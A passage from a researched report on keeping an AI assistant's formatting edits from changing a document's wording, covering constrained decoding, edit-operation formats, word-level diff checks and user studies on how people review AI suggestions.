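| A break every five sentences | 22.4% | 3.30 |
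| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plus a rule for "(Laughter)" | 54.0% | 3.55 |
| Published paragraphs | – | 3.50 |

The published transcripts put notes such as "(Laughter)" in their own paragraphs. Adding a rule to do the same raised agreement by 13 points but did not improve the rating. There is often more than one good place for a paragraph break, so low agreement does not necessarily mean bad paragraphs.

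The ratings are encouraging but don't show that the model's paragraphs were better than the published ones. Four people gave 30 ratings each, or about 24 for each row of the table, so a difference of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Even text with a paragraph break every five sentences got fairly similar ratings.

Retkowski and Waibel did not compare these paragraphs with ones the same models produced without the constraint, so the test doesn't show whether the constraint affected quality. *The Format Tax* (2026) offers some indirect reassurance, as it found only a small difference in accuracy between constrained and unconstrained decoding when models had to answer in a set format and were given the same prompt.

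### Adding punctuation, accents and tags

In *LLaMA based Punctuation Restoration With Forward Pass Only Decoding*, Pang, Paul and colleagues (2024) used a single model pass to check whether punctuation belonged after each word. A separate pass for each word would be much slower. They gave a trained model the unpunctuated text twice, once as the input and once as if it were the model's own answer. A language model predicts the next token at every point in a text it reads, so one pass produced a prediction after each word of the supposed answer. If the prediction was a punctuation mark, software inserted it. Otherwise, the software ignored the prediction and kept the original word.

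This was about 20 times as fast as ordinary generation. Full stops and question marks were about as accurate as before, but the score for commas fell from 0.74 to 0.66. The model had to judge each position with no punctuation in the text before it, because the software had not yet inserted any.

In a slower version, the software inserts the first mark and runs the model again, so "hello how are you" becomes "hello, how are you" and then "hello, how are you?" On long video transcripts, this raised the score for commas from 0.63 to 0.87 and was still nearly 11 times as fast as ordinary generation. Pang and colleagues did not test ordinary generation on those transcripts, so it is unclear whether the slower version is as accurate.

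A developer can also remove the model's ability to write words. *Mark My Words* (Pulipaka, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaced the final layer of a small Gemma model with one that can only choose among 30 punctuation labels or none. The model also reads the words on both sides of each position, which an ordinary chatbot can't do while it is writing. But it can only add punctuation, so a developer would need to train another model to choose headings or bullets.

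In Arabic, keeping every letter may not be enough to preserve the meaning. Writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, called diacritics, so the same letters can have different meanings. *Constrained CTC Decoding for Efficient Diacritic Restoration* (Marew, Keleg and Aldarmaki, 2026) gives an example that can mean either "the girl drank the medicine" or "the girl was made to drink the medicine", depending on the diacritics.

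Marew and colleagues restored the diacritics using a recording of the speech and a plain transcript. Their software kept every letter of the transcript unchanged and left a slot after each one, where a speech-recognition model could put a diacritic or nothing. When the same model transcribed the recordings without this constraint, it got 10% of the words wrong in classical Arabic and 20% in modern news, not counting diacritic errors. Keeping the letters unchanged eliminated those errors, but 13% of the classical words and 30% of the news words still had wrong diacritics.

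Štulc and Drchal's method is more general and could suit many formatting requests. The model writes out the whole text with tags, while software controls each step:

1. The software keeps track of how much of the original the model has copied.
2. Before each new token, it finds every token that would continue the original exactly and every token that would form part of a permitted tag.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and the model picks from those that remain.
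4. The model can stop only after it has copied the entire text.

After "six weeks.", the model could therefore continue with "We" or open a tag, but it could not write "14". Tags can start or end inside a word, so a user could bold a single syllable.

Of 255,312 outputs produced with this constraint, only 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the text. None contained a copying error. In half of the failures, the model ran out of room before it finished copying, and in the other half it never finished reasoning. Because such failures are possible, the strip-and-compare check is still worth running at the end. The constraint did not measurably slow the models down, although they still had to write out every word.

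The tags were sometimes misplaced. On a dataset of names, 12.8% of the tags had the right label but covered the wrong stretch of text. On toxic comments, the smallest model's score fell from 28.7 to 13.2 when Štulc and Drchal added the constraint. The constrained models tended to tag too much, perhaps because a model has to decide at every possible place whether to open a tag as it copies. Štulc and Drchal tested labels such as "person" and "organisation", and nobody seems to have tried the method with labels such as "bold" and "heading".

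The guarantee applies to a slightly standardised version of the text. Computers can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the software converts such characters to a single form before the model starts. Readers would not notice the change, but a byte-by-byte comparison of the files would detect it.

A more common kind of constrained decoding, often called structured output, forces a model's answer into a format such as JSON but doesn't protect the wording, because the model can write any text inside each field. Štulc and Drchal asked models to quote passages from a text in JSON. About 9% of the passages the models returned could not be found in the text, whether or not software enforced the format.

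### Formatting instructions that contain no text

The model can return a list of instructions, such as "make this paragraph a bullet", instead of the document, and ordinary software can carry them out.

Google Docs has an interface for programs in which formatting text and changing its words are separate requests. According to Google's *Work with lists*, a request to create bullets contains a range of positions and a bullet style, but no text. Other requests change the style of text or paragraphs, insert text, or replace it. A developer could accept only the bullet and style requests from a model.

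That rule would be slightly too strict for the patient example. Google Docs adds bullets to whole paragraphs, and both sentences are in the same paragraph. To split them, the model has to insert a line break, which starts a new paragraph, according to Google's *Structural edit rules and behavior*. The developer would therefore have to allow insertions that contain only a line break. Nested lists need another exception for tabs, because Google Docs sets a bullet's level by counting the tabs in front of the paragraph.

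Quill, a text editor for web pages, can express the whole change in one short list. In the format that Quill's *Delta* describes, "retain" keeps a number of characters and can change their formatting. The bullet for a line belongs to the line break at its end. The patient example would look like this:

```
{ ops: [
  { retain: 28 },
  { insert: "\n", attributes: { list: "bullet" } },
  { delete: 1 },
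  { retain: 67 },
  { retain: 1, attributes: { list: "bullet" } }
] }
```

These instructions keep the first sentence, end it with a bulleted line break, delete the space between the sentences, keep the second sentence, and add a bullet to its line. The instructions contain none of the 19 words.

Software could accept this list under three rules: "retain" is always allowed, "insert" may add only line breaks, and "delete" may remove only spaces. It has to check deletions against the original document, because a "delete" instruction gives the number of characters but not which ones.

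Formatting can also hide words without deleting them. White text on a white page is invisible, and crossed-out text looks deleted. Quill's documentation includes an example that colours the word "White" white. Developers should therefore limit the permitted styles as well as operations.

The main practical problem is that the model has to count characters. If it put 27 instead of 28 in the first line, the "delete" instruction would remove the full stop instead of the space. Software that enforced the three rules would then refuse the whole list, and the user would get no bullets. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested how well Llama 3.3 70B could mark the names in a text. The model scored 27.7 out of 100 when it gave only character positions, 70.0 when the text included each word's position, and 82.8 when it copied the text and added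 tags. Counting is even harder in Google Docs, where many emoji take up two positions instead of one.

Software can do the counting instead. It could number the sentences and ask the model which ones should start a bullet:

> 1: The trial ran for six weeks.
> 2: We think 14 of the 20 patients improved, but two dropped out early.

The model would answer "1, 2", and the software would work out the positions. A wrong number would put a bullet in the wrong place but could not change a word. Semin and colleagues suspect that numbers inside a text make it harder for a model to understand, so numbering whole sentences might work better than numbering every word, though they did not test this.

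The model could also identify a place by quoting the words there, as it does in a search-and-replace edit. But models tend to correct small irregularities in text they quote. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to list the place names in a text that contained "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, it wrote "Saint-Gaudens", which did not match. If the software skips any quotation it can't find, the only harm is some missing formatting.

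### Headings and other new words

Adding headings requires words that are not in the original. The model can return the headings separately, each with the number of the sentence it should precede. The software can then insert them and check that the rest of the text is unchanged. This protects the body text, but the software does not check the headings themselves.

Even if the model had to take its headings from the original, they could still change its meaning. Semin and colleagues developed a method called LogitMatch that limits part of a model's answer to passages from the input. Under a similar limit, a model could still copy "14 of the 20 patients improved" word for word as a heading but leave out the researcher's hedge, "We think".

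Citation styles need exceptions too. A developer could apply the strict check to everything outside the reference list and write specific rules for the changes allowed inside it. Those rules would have to be narrow, because a check that skipped the whole reference list would miss a reworded title like the one in the Anthropic lawyers' citations.

### When the layout carries meaning

The strip-and-compare check ignores line breaks and indentation, which can carry meaning in poems and code. Software should either compare poems and code character by character or not format them.

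Formatting can also change the meaning of ordinary prose without changing its words. In the sentence "We think 14 of the 20 patients improved", an assistant could put everything after "We think" in bold. Someone skimming the page might read only the bold part and miss the uncertainty. A check for identical words can't detect this, and no simple rule would. A developer could allow bold only for whole sentences, but many users would find that too restrictive.

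### What works with an ordinary chatbot

Retkowski and Waibel's method needs the model's token probabilities, and Štulc and Drchal's needs control over which token the model picks next. Both work with an open model that developers run themselves. Štulc and Drchal point out that their method can't work through a chat service that returns only text.

The other methods need only the model's answer. A developer who uses a commercial chatbot could number the sentences, ask only for the positions of the breaks and have software build the document. If a request is too complicated for this, the chatbot could write out the whole text, and software could compare the words with the original. If they differed, the software could apply the new layout to the original text and run the check again.

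People who paste text into a chat window have fewer options, because the chatbot's reply goes straight to the screen. They can still paste both versions into a separate program that runs the check, but they will do so only if they suspect a problem or make a habit of checking.

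## Can users catch unrequested changes by reviewing them?

Most people who ask a chatbot for formatting don't use a program to compare the two versions, so they have to spot changes by reading. This is easier when the software marks each change, but people still accept many bad edits. Nobody appears to have measured how often people notice changed words in a text they asked an assistant to format, so the closest evidence comes from studies of writing and revision.

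### How current products show edits

In writing programs, tracked changes show what the assistant inserted and deleted, and the user can accept or reject each change. The user can also select which passage to edit, and choose how much to change by using separate commands for proofreading and rewriting.

| Where the user asks | What happens to the text | Does the software mark the changes? |
|---|---|---|
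| Google Docs, newer Gemini tools | Suggestions appear in the document | Yes |
| Word, Copilot's edit mode | Copilot changes the document directly | Only if Track Changes is on |
| Word, selected passage | Copilot offers a new version | Microsoft's instructions don't mention it |
| Apple's Proofread command | The user gets a corrected version | Not consistently |
| ChatGPT or Claude, ordinary chat | The reply contains a new version | Usually not |

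Google Docs gives users the most control by default. According to Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs*, users can accept Gemini's suggestions one at a time or all at once, and they can ask for formatting, such as a new font for every heading. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the suggestions stay private until the user approves them. An older version of the tool instead offers a block of new text that the user can insert, use to replace the original, or close.

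The newer tool also has a "Bulletize" command, in the same menu as "Elaborate" and "Summarize". Google doesn't say whether Bulletize keeps the user's wording, so the result is worth checking.

Copilot in Word opens with its edit mode on, according to Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word*. A user who only wants advice can select "Chat only", which leaves the document unchanged. In shared documents, Copilot shows a preview of its edits and waits for approval.

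Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent on whether Copilot can turn on Track Changes. *Edit with Copilot in Word* warns that it can't, but Hendrich (2026), in *Copilot in Word*, announced a preview version that can, which Microsoft planned to release generally by early July 2026. Users can avoid the uncertainty by turning on Track Changes themselves before they ask for an edit. They should also check any comments, because Copilot may delete a comment when it edits the attached paragraph.

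For a selected passage, Microsoft's *Edit content and rewrite* lets users replace the original or insert the new version below it. Inserting it below is safer because both versions stay on the page.

Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* lists Proofread and Rewrite as separate commands but doesn't explain how either shows its changes. In earlier instructions, Apple said Proofread underlined every change, explained each one and let users switch back to the original. But when a writer for 9to5Mac (2025) used Proofread on an iPad, it didn't highlight anything. The writer replaced the paragraph, then pressed undo and redo several times before seeing that Proofread had correctly changed "I'm" to "I".

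9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* reported that a test version of the iPhone's software had replaced the panel of separate buttons with requests to Siri in the user's own words. If users have to describe the edit themselves, its scope may again depend on their phrasing. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026) also described automatic spelling and grammar suggestions that appear as people type. Before Apple announced these suggestions, MacRumors' *Apple Expanding AI Writing Tools With Grammar Checker in iOS 27* (2026) said users would be able to accept them individually or all at once.

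ChatGPT and Claude also work outside the ordinary chat window. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's Canvas editor lets users select a passage and ask for suggestions about it. In April 2026, Anthropic released a Claude plugin for Word. The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot in Word can now track changes and manage comments* describes the plugin as similar to Copilot's new features.

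### Early tests of suggestions and selection

For *Beyond the Chat* (2023), Laban, Vig and colleagues asked 64 US office workers what they did when a chatbot returned a new version of their document. Most said they moved the changes they wanted into their own draft by hand, but 17% said they copied the whole new version.

The researchers built an editor called InkSync, in which GPT-4 suggested edits inside the document. The software coloured the inserted and deleted words, and the user could accept or dismiss each edit. If an edit added new information, InkSync showed a warning and offered web searches to check the information.

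In the first study, 52 people improved travel emails, spending five minutes with each of three interfaces. They rated suggestions in the document easier to use than suggestions in a separate chat, 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.2. But their emails still had nearly as many typos and informal phrases, 11.6 on average compared with 12.8.

In the second study, Laban and colleagues secretly told the model to include false information in about half of its replies. The 35 participants kept only 23.4% of the false edits out of their emails without warnings or searches, and 43.5% with both. When another participant then checked the AI's additions, the two participants together caught 73%.

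The participants had little time and were writing about places they probably didn't know well, such as Madagascar. People should notice a change to their own words more easily than a false claim about a distant country. But InkSync's warning would not help with the patient example, because deleting "We think" adds no information.

DirectGPT, another early system, let users select the passage they wanted to change. The model rewrote only that passage and the software put it back, so the rest of the text could not change. In *DirectGPT*, Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023) had 12 people edit stories, code and drawings with this system and with a copy of ChatGPT that used the same model.

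With DirectGPT, people took 56 seconds per task, compared with nearly two minutes with the ChatGPT copy, and wrote about half as many prompts. One participant said that checking whether ChatGPT had changed only the right thing was "basically impossible". Another, who often used ChatGPT to look over their writing, complained that it ended up "changing the entire text".

Three-quarters of the tasks involved changing particular parts, which suited DirectGPT. Selection helps less when someone wants a whole report formatted, because they have to select all of it.

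### Comments attached to the text

In 2025, Lou and colleagues tested a more recent design, their system AnchoredAI, which attached the model's comments to the relevant words, as a colleague might in a shared document. University students revised essays with this system and with an ordinary chat, spending eight minutes on each essay. The table's figures for text changed and pasted come from revisions to grammar, word choice and style. The students rated control and mental demand once for each system, after they had also used it to revise the structure of another essay.

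| Measure | Chat | Attached comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the essay changed | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Words pasted at a time | 199 | 35 |
| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 52 | 81 |

In the chat condition, changes often spread to nearby text that didn't need them, which Lou and colleagues call a "splatter" effect. One student described reading over the revised essay, deciding it looked good, and copying all of it. With comments, the same student had to think about which changes to make.

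Smaller changes aren't always better, and the comments clearly took more effort to use. When the students worked on structure instead of style, the two systems led to similar amounts of change. The students also weren't editing their own essays, so they may have cared less about keeping the wording. Still, the difference in the style task was large, and the extra effort may be worthwhile for someone who wants only light edits.

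### Do people read the edits they accept?

Marking each edit doesn't ensure that people read it. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write short research proposals and gave each student eight AI suggestions. Four were sound, and four had planted flaws, such as a made-up theory with fake references. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another also had to write a reason for each decision.

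| Result | Decision only (65 students) | Decision and reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 2 minutes 3 seconds |
| Median time, other students | 2 minutes 1 second | 4 minutes 57 seconds |

In the group that didn't give reasons, the students who accepted every suggestion typically spent less than seven seconds on each, which is very little time to read it and consider whether it suits the proposal.

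Asking for separate decisions may not have made students more selective. A third group had an "accept all" option, and 32% chose it. Giving reasons helped students reject flawed suggestions without making them reject more good ones. However, some students gave very little reasoning, and a few wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion.

These suggestions concerned theories, data and structure, so judging them required more knowledge than noticing a missing word would. The exercise was also anonymous, and some students may not have cared much about the result. But people who want a document formatted quickly may not be much more careful, and few would agree to explain their decision on every edit.

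*TreeWriter* (2026) reports similar behavior among users of its writing tool, which divides long documents into sections and highlights AI edits. Users valued the highlighting, but many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though the tool asked for confirmation. In the ordinary editor used for comparison, the AI sometimes turned whole paragraphs into headings, and one participant asked to use a separate diff tool.

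Some people read an edit but judge it leniently. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), some participants accepted suggested text as long as it did not contradict what they planned to write. An edit that removed "We think" could easily pass that test, since the researcher does believe the patients improved.

Users may also be less likely to change polished text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors made substantially fewer edits to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, mainly because of qualities of the text such as readability. A neat list might have the same effect on someone checking a formatted document, though the study did not test this.

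In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs on political issues. An AI model then wrote its own version from each person's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the issue, and the person had to make any edits needed for it to reflect their opinion. People changed the AI's version only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were small.

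Readers thought the AI-assisted paragraphs expressed more extreme opinions, which most of the writers had said they didn't want. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a warning about such effects before they edited the text. The warning did not reliably affect how often they made changes.

This doesn't prove they missed the differences. Writers preferred the AI's version 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. People may notice a change and like it, as with the essay writers who were satisfied despite losing their voice. But someone who has to keep an approved text word for word still needs to know about the change.

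Other readers are unlikely to catch what the user misses. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants' accuracy was near chance when they judged whether AI had altered a post, and heavier alterations were no easier to detect. Participants never saw the original posts, and most readers of a formatted report don't see the original text either.

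### How the work grows with the number of changes

Nobody seems to have tested how review quality falls as the number of changes rises, but Tao and colleagues' timings give a rough idea of the effort. The students who didn't accept everything and didn't have to give reasons spent about 15 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, 40 changes would take ten minutes. Many wording changes would take less time to judge, but a user would also have to find any that the software had not marked.

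Missing even one change can matter. A careful reader with an independent 90% chance of noticing each change would catch all of them 73% of the time if there were three, but only 35% of the time if there were ten. These chances may not be independent in practice, because finding one change might make someone read the rest more carefully, while a long run of harmless changes might make them careless.

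Lawyers checking a court filing missed Claude's citation errors, so even people with a strong reason to be careful can overlook changed words.

### Separating words from layout

An ordinary diff can make formatting changes harder to review, because it mixes new line breaks and symbols with changes to the wording. Suppose an assistant turns the trial report into two bullets but drops "We think". If the original is stored as one line, a line-by-line diff looks like this:

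```
-The trial ran for six weeks. We think 14 of the 20 patients improved, but two dropped out early.
+- The trial ran for six weeks.
+- 14 of the 20 patients improved, but two dropped out early.
```

The diff marks the whole original as deleted and both bullets as new. It would do the same even if the assistant had kept every word, so the user has to compare the sentences to find the missing phrase. In a long report, nearly every line might be marked as new.

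Software could instead run the strip-and-compare check and show the user only the words that differ:

```
The trial ran for six weeks. [-We think-] 14 of the 20 patients
improved, but two dropped out early.
```

Now the missing phrase is the only marked change. An interface could show marked changes next to the formatted page, so that the user could judge the layout from the page and decide on each wording change separately. If the words were identical, the interface could show that there were no wording changes to review.

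Some existing tools come close to separating wording changes from formatting changes. Microsoft Word can hide tracked formatting changes while still showing insertions and deletions, although it counts new paragraph breaks as insertions. Git, which developers use to track versions of files, can compare files word by word and ignore line breaks, but it treats each new bullet symbol as an added word.

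This view works best when the order of the text stays the same, because a moved sentence would still appear as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. It also doesn't help if the user clicks "accept all", but one or two marked phrases are much easier to read than a page full of coloured lines. Researchers could test this by removing a phrase from a formatted text and comparing how often people notice the omission with each kind of diff.

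### Asking for errors instead of a corrected text

Users can also ask the assistant to report problems without changing the text. In October 2025, the blogger Dr. Drang published such a prompt for proofreading in *LLM proofreading update*. Dr. Drang asks ChatGPT or Claude to find typographical and grammatical errors, then adds, "Do not make any changes, just tell me what you think should be changed." Dr. Drang also tells the model to ignore quotations, web addresses and code, and to leave out style suggestions.

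Both chatbots were fairly good at finding missing words and inconsistent tenses. They also reported some errors that weren't there, but few enough that Dr. Drang didn't mind. When the user makes the corrections, a false alarm takes a few seconds to read and does not change the text.

The harder problem was locating the errors in the document, because both chatbots at first gave line numbers that made no sense. Dr. Drang solved this with a small program that numbers the lines as it pastes them into the chat, leaving the original file unchanged. The prompt tells the model to use those numbers. Here too, it works better to have ordinary software do the counting.

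The method takes more work than accepting a corrected text, and a user who trusts a false alarm can still make a bad correction. It suits a blog post with five typos better than a manuscript with 500. For formatting, the user could ask where the paragraph breaks should go and add them by hand. This is practical for ten breaks but tedious for a long list of references.

Users who want both proofreading and formatting can do them separately. They can correct the errors first, save that version, then ask for formatting alone and compare the wording with the saved copy. Any difference in wording is unrequested, so they don't have to work out which changes were meant as corrections.
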